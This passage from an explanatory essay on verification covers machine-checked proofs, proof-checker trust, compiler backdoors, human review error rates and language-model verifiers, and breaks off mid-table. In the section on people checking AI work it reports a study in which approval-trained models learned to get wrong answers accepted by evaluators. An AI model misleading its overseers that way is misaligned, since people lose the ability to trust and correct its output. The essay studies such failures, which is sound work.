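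People also disagreed about the theorem itself. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI had solved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Whether the prize rules describe the problem that mathematicians cared about is a question of validation, not verification.

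### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

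Alpöge released the proof as Lean code with a short note instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the code's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Nobody could read it all, so acceptance of the proof depended almost entirely on machine checking.

The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. The main checks correspond to different parts of the trusted base.

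- To check the statement, they used two tools to compare it with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib.
- To check for hidden assumptions, Andrew Sutherland of MIT listed the axioms. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard ones, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
- To guard against a faulty kernel, Sutherland ran independent checkers. nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another checker, con-leche, in just over three. lean4lean accepted every file, though five of them first hit a limit on the number of steps and had to be run again.
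- To keep malicious code away from the checkers, they used an exported copy that contained no runnable programs.

*Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian news report, adds that the official kernel was still re-checking the complete export on 22 November. The kernel had already checked the files one by one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

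The comparison with Mathlib matters most for doubts about the specification, because Mathlib's definition existed before the proof and the people who wrote it had no stake in the proof. The definition is short enough for a person to read, but it relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so an error there would carry over. Mathematicians have used that definition of the zeta function to prove familiar facts, such as that the function equals π²/6 at 2, which makes such an error less likely. Sutherland also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

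The proof could be another Collatz disproof, exploiting a fault that nobody has found. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. One of Selsam's faults from the summer was in both Lean's kernel and nanoda, which is a reason for some caution. Still, a proof that exploited a fault would have to get past several current checkers. It would also have little need for 17 million lines, though an attacker could add them as padding.

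By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. They leave time for people to understand the proof, which no checker can do for them, and by then it may also be much clearer whether the proof is correct.

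### Does every checker need a checker?

If nanoda checks Lean's kernel, something should presumably check nanoda, and something else should check that checker. The chain must go on forever, loop back to an earlier checker, or end with one that nobody has checked. Yampolskiy concluded from this regress that no verifier can give complete certainty, and that AI is therefore unverifiable.

The first half of this is right. The second half follows only if verification requires certainty, and by that standard nothing can be verified. Even multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 wouldn't verify that 8,633 is not prime, because the person multiplying might have made a mistake. A standard that rules out this check can't help anyone decide which AI systems to trust, or distinguish a proof accepted by five kernels from a model's statement that its own work is correct.

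A chain of checkers can also give a great deal of confidence without being infinite. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a kernel has a fault affecting a particular proof, and that a second checker would miss one such fault in ten. The chance of an undetected fault is then 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the second checker is broken and would miss everything. This raises the figure only to

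0.01 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.109%

A doubt about the second checker matters only if the kernel has a fault too, so doubts further along the chain tend to matter less. The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate for a prover that searches for faults. That is a reason to improve the estimates, but it doesn't make every verdict worthless.

Eventually it makes more sense to work on another part of the trusted base. If a verdict depends on k parts, and part i has a probability εᵢ of failing in a way that affects it, the probability that any part does so is at most

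ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

This holds whether or not the failures are independent. If the theorem's statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, reducing the kernel's contribution from 0.1% to 0.01% hardly changes the total chance of error. For Navier–Stokes, people questioned the statement and the paper far more than the kernel.

A better reason to worry about uncertainty is that a powerful AI system may make a huge number of decisions. If it makes a million, and a separate check on each has a one-in-a-million chance of missing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. With a single proof that covers every decision, the risk from a faulty proof checker doesn't grow with the number of decisions. But as earlier sections explained, nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large language model. This obstacle is much more specific than the regress, and future research might remove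 it.

### Why a theory can't vouch for itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits our ability to end the chain with a checker that proves its own soundness. If a theory T meets the conditions of the first incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency.

A short proof uses the program S from the earlier discussion of incompleteness, which halts if it finds a proof in T that S never halts.

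1. Suppose S halts. Then T contains a proof that S never halts. But T can also prove that S does halt, by following its run step by step, so T is inconsistent.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "if T is consistent, S never halts".
3. If T also proved that it is consistent, it would prove that S never halts. S would eventually find this proof and halt, and T would be inconsistent by step 1.

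If a checker accepts every proof in the theory T, the statement "this checker never accepts a proof of False" implies that T is consistent. So if T is consistent, T can't prove that statement. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the limit to other statements. For any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T already proves P.

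To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Add "P is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T*. T* proves that T doesn't prove P. This amounts to proving that T* is consistent, because adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent, which means T proves P.

This makes it harder for a system to hand over to a successor. The system might try to establish that whatever its successor proves is true, without checking each proof, but it can't do this in general if both use the same theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the "Löbian obstacle" in 2013.

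Neither theorem prevents a stronger theory from proving that a weaker one is consistent. In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a description of its own logic in two ways. He proved that a weaker version, without the axiom that infinite sets exist, is consistent, and he proved the same of the full version after adding a stronger axiom. Someone who doubts the logic may doubt the stronger axiom even more.

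The theorems also allow a more practical kind of self-verification, in which T proves that a program follows T's rules exactly, because this doesn't require proving that the rules are consistent. This kind of guarantee was missing in July. De Moura's postmortem describes the Collatz fault as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

### What verified checkers prove

Researchers have built several proof checkers that come with proofs of their own.

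| Checker | What its developers proved | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Its machine code accepts only true statements of its logic | The proof assistant HOL4 and a model of the processor |
| Candle | Its machine code accepts only statements that follow in higher-order logic | The same, and a set theory strong enough to give that logic a meaning |
| MetaRocq | A checker for a large part of Rocq's language accepts exactly what the rules allow | Rocq itself, and that calculations in its theory always terminate |
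| Lean4Lean | Parts of a checker follow a formal description of Lean's theory | Lean itself; the full proof was unfinished when Mario Carneiro introduced it in 2024 |

Jared Davis's Milawa shows how a chain of proof checkers can start with a simple one. Its first checker accepts only very simple steps, which makes proofs long. Davis used it to verify a more capable checker by proving that whatever the new one accepts, the old one could also accept, given a longer proof. He then used the new checker to verify the next, and so on. Davis and Magnus Myreen later verified the whole system in HOL4, down to its machine code.

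Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. It runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so users don't need to trust an ordinary compiler to translate Candle correctly.

MetaRocq's developers assume that all calculations in Rocq's theory terminate, and prove the rest. They have to assume termination because if Rocq could prove it, Rocq could also prove its own theory consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. Their work still removes a large source of error, since faults in implementing the rules have been much more common than faults in the rules themselves.

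Lean4Lean, which is only partly verified, shared the fault behind the Collatz disproof. It shows the risk of trusting such a checker too much, because a proof about one part of a program doesn't protect against mistakes in another.

Mint reports that two checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. If so, these formal proofs address the most worrying weakness of the summer. But this guarantee must depend on assumptions, including a theory at least strong enough to prove that Lean's rules are consistent, and on whatever checked the formal proofs.

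### Trust in compilers

Even a kernel with perfect source code could be unsafe. Computers run machine code, which a compiler produces from the source, and most compilers are compiled by an earlier version of themselves. Ken Thompson described how an attacker could exploit this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

An attacker changes a compiler so that it does two things. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version. The attacker then removes the changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the compiler's existing machine code will still add the changes to every new version it compiles. A similar attack could make a proof kernel accept some secret "proof" of False.

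David Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Suppose we have a compiler's source code and its machine code A, which should be what the compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

1. Compile the source with an unrelated compiler, and call the result B. B's machine code will probably look different from A's, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. Compile the same source with B, and call the result C.
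3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A contains no attack, A and B are two versions of the same program, so they should produce identical machine code from the same source. If C matches A, A corresponds to the source, unless the second compiler contains the same attack. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler used this method on the widely used GCC compiler and on a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack, which the method detected.

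The second compiler can have faults, as long as it compiles this one source correctly. But the method works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same machine code, which isn't true of programs that record the time or date, for example. It also shows only that the machine code matches the source, so somebody still has to read the source to find any attack there.

The last thing to check is the hardware. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. No inspection of a program's source code or machine code could have revealed this. Checking a proof on different types of processor guards against such design faults, and repeating the check helps guard against temporary faults. Unwire.hk reports that dozens of people recompiled the Riemann proof on their own machines and found no errors.

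## How reliable are people and communities as verifiers?

Several proof checkers have accepted the Riemann proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules still require mathematicians in general to accept it. Most theorems have no machine-checked proof, so acceptance by people is the only check on them. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how mathematicians come to accept a proof, and argues that nothing similar could happen for proofs about programs.

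### Proof as a social process

In their account, a proof begins as a message that a mathematician explains to a colleague at a blackboard. If friends find it neither exciting nor believable, a wise author reconsiders. Otherwise the author writes a draft, which goes to referees and then to the readers of a journal. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Each of these steps may expose a mistake. After enough of them, mathematicians treat the theorem as established, though hardly anyone writes out the formal proof that is supposed to exist in principle.

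The process can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. The Japanese group backed down only after a third group's proof agreed with the Americans'.

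Mathematicians can also reuse a result without noticing that its proof is faulty. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky recalled that several groups had studied one of his papers in seminars from 1993 on and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed that a key lemma was wrong. He found the mistake himself some years later, and a weaker lemma was enough for every application. People who build on a theorem mostly test whether its consequences make sense, so they can miss a bad proof if the theorem is true.

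### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs could never go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so anyone who believed it would be acting on blind faith. They also predicted that the message would never appear for a real system.

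The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor. By his later summary, he agreed that the paper made some excellent observations, but objected that it offered a choice between engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

The prediction failed in 2009, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Testing also suggests that such proofs deserve confidence. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that hardly anyone has read from end to end but that a proof checker has checked in full. They found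 bugs in CompCert's unverified parts, but six processor-years of testing found no case of wrong code in the verified parts.

Two of their other objections have held up better. The first is that a program's requirements begin as informal ideas, so the step from there to a formal specification can't itself be formal. The second is that a match between program and specification is worth little if the two aren't independent. When a check fails, programmers change one to match the other, and after enough rounds the two may agree on the same mistake. When a language model writes both, this problem is present from the start.

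### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof is about an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, while a program running on a computer is a physical process. Logic alone can't establish what a physical process will do. That takes observation, which never gives certainty. He did not think social acceptance was what mattered, since a community can agree on an invalid proof.

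Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to call the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly, treating the dispute as a case of a general fact about applied mathematics. A proof is about a model, and somebody has to judge separately whether the model fits the world. The same is true when engineers calculate the load on a bridge, and their calculations are still useful.

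Fetzer was right about what a proof covers, and this matters in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions about what surrounded the verified parts. A test runs the compiled code on a real processor, so it can catch faults of this kind, which a proof assumes are absent.

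### Surveyability

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by reducing it to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked in over 1,000 hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that this was a new kind of proof. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can understand and check the whole argument. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so he concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on something like a laboratory experiment.

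Paul Teller answered Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people recognise a proof, and isn't part of what makes something a proof. On that view, the computer extended mathematicians' ability to check proofs, as a telescope extends an astronomer's ability to see. Tymoczko's critics also pointed out that mathematicians had long relied on calculations that few readers repeat.

Later attempts to check Appel and Haken's proof suggest that its length was a bigger obstacle than its use of a computer. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read it in the 1990s, they soon gave up and wrote their own, which needed only 633 cases. As far as they knew, nobody had checked all of the part that people were meant to check by hand. Georges Gonthier settled most remaining doubts in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq.

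### The refereeing of the Kepler proof

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was an even harder test for human verifiers. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, assigned it to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

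After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it because they had run out of energy. The journal published the text part of the proof in 2005. Nobody could say where the 99% figure came from, and there was no record of checks that later readers could build on.

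Hales had already started a project in 2003 to formalise the whole proof. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, says Hales wanted to convince the world that the proof was correct. He and 21 co-authors finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The formalisation confirmed the referees' verdict, but along the way Hales and his colleagues published a list of corrections to the original proof, which fixed mistakes the referees had missed.

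### Do a third of mathematical papers contain errors?

Yampolskiy writes that "at least a third" of mathematical publications are estimated to contain errors, and many others have repeated the figure. His only source is Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1995), which says "anecdotal evidence" suggests that "as many as" a third of papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, including false theorems. Lamport gave no count, and his "as many as" does not support Yampolskiy's "at least".

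Nobody seems to have measured how often papers contain mistakes, which would mean checking a random sample thoroughly. De Millo and colleagues found five footnotes in one short history of set theory that each reported a mistaken, withdrawn or contradicted claim. But this and the many other anecdotes don't show how many papers had no mistakes. The rate would also depend on whether a gap that any expert could fill counts as an error.

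Mathematicians don't always agree on whether a short proof is valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof of a result in undergraduate calculus. About a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. Most of those who accepted it still did so after reading another mathematician's reason for rejecting it.

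### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. They mainly tested whether reviewers would find more weaknesses if the authors' names were hidden or if reviewers had to sign their reports, and neither helped. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the same journal three papers with nine major errors each. Some reviewers received training, which made little difference. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), by William Baxt and colleagues, reports a similar trial at an emergency-medicine journal.

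Researchers have also measured how well people find faults in code. Glenford Myers (1978) asked 59 experienced professionals to find the errors in a 63-statement program, some by running it and some by reading it. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application and look for security faults.

| Study | What people examined | Known faults | Average found |
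|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Medical paper | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three medical papers | 9 major errors in each | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 |
| Baxt and colleagues | Medical paper | 10 major errors | About 3.4 |
| Myers | Program of 63 statements | 15 | About 5 |
| Edmundson and colleagues | Web application | 7 | About 2.3 |

In all five, people found between a quarter and about a third of the faults. These figures are not false acceptance rates, because a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal error without listing the others. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, the reviewers' verdicts were much better than their lists of errors. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended acceptance, while 117 recommended rejection and most of the others wanted a revision.

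Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any one serious error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one of k errors is then

1 − 0.7^k

If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is 97% for a paper with ten errors but only 30% for a paper with one. So reviewers are much better at rejecting bad work than at finding the single mistake in good work. Proofs are the worst case for reviewers, because one wrong step invalidates the whole proof.

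Inspection procedures can do better. Michael Fagan (1976), who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, reported that they found 82% of the errors eventually discovered in one project. Nobody knows how many errors remained, whereas in the experiments above the researchers knew most of the faults in advance.

### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested whether its acceptance decisions are repeatable. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

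In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often overall because they both rejected most submissions. If every paper has a right verdict, one committee was wrong in each disagreement, so the committees' average error rate in 2021 was at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because both committees may have been wrong about some papers they agreed on.

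But some papers may not have a right verdict. The committees were judging whether papers were correct, but also whether they were interesting and original, which reasonable people disagree about. So the experiments measure how vague the conference's specification is as much as how careful its reviewers are.

### People checking the work of AI

Language models have given people more work to check and have made faulty work look better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied the common practice of training models on human approval. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but training that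 rewards whatever people approve also rewards mistakes that people don't notice.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who saw a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without making the answers any more accurate. A model can produce a long explanation with almost no effort, so length isn't the sign of effort it would be from a human author.

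People still catch things that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench tests, some for faults and others for poor quality. They also reviewed changes that people had written and the projects had adopted, and would have accepted only 68% of those. Human verdicts are therefore noisy too, and METR adjusted for these rejections when it compared the maintainers with the tests.

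### Five physicists and 1,147 pages

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists have long used the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but without a rigorous mathematical foundation. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) describes the full problem, which is to prove that, for every symmetry group of a certain kind, the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed only the existence part.

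The proof was 1,147 pages long and came with about a million lines of Lean. OpenAI left its release to five physicists: David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. But for a computer-science result from the same day, OpenAI published the model's output at once while an outside group began work on an explanation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

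In a statement on 3 November, the physicists Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code were the standard ones, and whether the code matched the written argument. They did not try to referee the 1,147 pages line by line. A week later they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

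Douglas and colleagues found two problems that Lean could not have detected. On 25 November they reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

A commenter on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, explains why the first point is delicate. A construction might satisfy all the axioms for a quantum field theory and still be only a complicated way of building a theory of particles that never interact. It would then be like the sorting program that returns an empty list. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks to rule this out.

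The committee's verdict did not end the argument. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence". Roughly, this means showing that a series of approximations has some limit without establishing the limit's important properties. Woit says that OpenAI's proof shows only weak existence, and that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem is therefore wrong. Jaffe, one of the five, wrote the description with Edward Witten, who called the proof a "very important milestone", according to Mint. Woit and the committee disagree about which theorem would count as solving that half of the problem, not about a step in the proof.

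For a month, only the committee and OpenAI could examine the written proof, which kept it out of the process that De Millo and colleagues described. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing its results called for immediate publication. The committee argued that a short delay lets it publish a result with an account of what the result does and doesn't establish. But it accepted that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't also set it, and it released everything it had on 25 November. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the assessments of two related theories in the same manuscript "highly incomplete".

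The committee reached its verdict in about two weeks, while the Kepler referees took about four years to reach a less certain one. The main difference is that the physicists could use Lean to check the individual steps and spend their time on the specification.

### What makes human verdicts better

People are hardest to replace at judging whether a specification is the right one, because the standard is what people want. They don't necessarily do it well. People wrote the tests that accepted an empty list as a sorted one, and the physicists themselves disagree with Woit. But a person can at least notice that a theorem has missed the point, which a proof checker can't do because it has no information about what the theorem was meant to establish.

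Reviewers find more defects when they read code slowly. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed the records of programmers on a training course. Those who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code, and faster readers found fewer. A language model can write 200 lines in well under a minute, so reviewing its code at 200 lines an hour becomes the bottleneck, and a programmer can't keep up with the model and still really check the code.

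Competence matters too, but years of experience are a poor measure of it. In the study by Edmundson and colleagues, more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding security faults. Knowledge of the subject probably matters more. It took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory to see that OpenAI's theorem was too weak.

Short steps help because a reader can't skip over a gap without noticing. In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls using a half-page proof from John Kelley's well-known topology textbook for a class. After adding five pages of explanation, he discovered that the proof was wrong. Some twenty years later he wanted to use it as an example of a convincing false proof, but when he reread it he could see nothing wrong. He then rewrote it as small numbered steps, each with its own justification, and found the error again within minutes.

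Finally, a human verifier's false acceptance rate can rise as faults become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If this also holds for reading code, people will miss a larger share of a model's mistakes as the model improves.

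Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that adds images of fake weapons to some of the X-ray pictures screeners see, which keeps them alert and records how many they miss. A company could similarly estimate its programmers' false acceptance rate by planting faults in AI-written code before they review it. The estimate would be too low if the planted faults were easier to spot than the model's own, and the company would have to make sure it removed every planted fault afterwards.

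## How reliable are trained models as verifiers?

Language models write more than people can check, so developers often use another model to check it. A trained verifier can read ordinary prose and doesn't need a formal specification. But nobody wrote the rules it follows, so nobody can prove it sound, and only experiments can show how often it is wrong.

### What the score means

Trained verifiers take four main forms.

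| What the verifier does | How developers make it | What its output means |
|---|---|---|
| Compares an answer with a reference answer | Train a model on labelled comparisons, or prompt a general model | The two answers do or don't agree |
| Scores a final result (an outcome reward model) | Train a model on solutions labelled right or wrong | How likely the final answer is to be right |
| Scores each step (a process reward model) | Train a model on solutions with a label for every step | How likely each step is to be right |
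| Writes a judgement | Prompt a general model, or train one on example critiques or with rewards for good verdicts | The verdict the model reached after giving its reasons |

The labels used to train a verifier affect what its scores mean. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so developers often automate it, as V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. A model tries several times to finish the solution from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. But an invalid step can still lead to a right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct.

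Other reward models learn from people's choices between two answers. In these, only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If the answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to 73%. This is an estimate of what people approve of, not of what is correct.

### When the right answer is known

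Comparing an answer with a reference is harder than matching text. "2 hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing, but a formula that equals the reference may still be wrong if the question asked for the simplest form.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B answered the questions, and experts judged 45% of its answers correct. The benchmark reports each verifier's accuracy and the share of correct answers it accepts. Combined with the 45%, these figures show roughly what share of wrong answers each verifier accepts.

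| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained for this task | 91% | 85% | About 4% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons first | 91% | 94% | About 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model that answers at once | 84% | 94% | About 25% |

The top two models, xVerify-9B-C and Qwen3-14B, have the same accuracy, but an acceptance from xVerify-9B-C multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 20, compared with about 9 for Qwen3-14B. xVerify-9B-C also wrongly rejects more answers, and in mathematics it accepted only 54% of the correct ones.

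Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the choice of model. When Li and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write up to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of eight, the share of correct biology answers it accepted fell from 83% to 29%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a harder test. They collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models, discarded those on which several verifiers agreed, and had people label the disputed cases. On this test, xVerify-9B-C scored 79%, down from 91% on the other benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored 81%, and Liu and colleagues' largest verifier scored 91%. Their verifier had an advantage because it was trained on other data from the same collection.

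### Judging without a reference answer

Many tasks have no reference answer, so the verifier has to judge without one whether an attempt succeeded. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model score two attempts at the same task. An ordinary judge reports only its most probable score, so the two attempts often tie. The paper instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. For example, if the model assigns 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, the attempt gets 4.6.

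In 100 evaluations of one pair of attempts, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale called 88 ties and preferred the correct attempt 12 times. With weighted averages and a 20-point scale, the model preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The second method revealed information that rounding had hidden, but it also replaced many ties with mistakes.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the method ranked 74.7% of pairs of attempts correctly with one evaluation and 77.5% when 16 evaluations were averaged, compared with 50% for random guessing. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors the model makes every time. These figures don't measure false acceptance, because a comparison produces a winner even when both attempts are wrong.

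A model's confidence in its verdicts may not help identify the wrong ones. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini whether texts agreed with their sources. The model assigned its verdict a probability above 99.9% in at least 99% of cases. A correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one only about half the time on two of three public datasets, no better than chance, and only 37% of the time on the third.

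Qi and colleagues had more success by looking for problems in the written reasoning, such as a step that contradicts the verdict. They tested this at Indeed, the recruitment company where they work, on three kinds of factual check by GPT-5.4-mini. Sending the flagged verdicts, 17–23% of the total, to people would have caught 71–88% of the errors. They chose the cut-off for flagging that worked best on their data, so the method may do less well on new cases.

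### Grading mathematical proofs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training label 888 model-written proofs, then asked models to judge the same proofs. The table's last column gives the factor by which a model's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Effect on the odds |
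|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 27% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 51% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 |

These rates don't apply to ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. But they show how differently models err. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected very few valid proofs and accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, and nearly all the valid proofs it rejected had only minor flaws, such as a conventional omission.

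A model can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure falls to 55% if a rejection counts only when its explanation matches the experts' analysis.

For *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model checked each proof eight times, and people then reviewed a sample of 600.

| Checks that found no error | Proofs that people accepted |
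|---|---|
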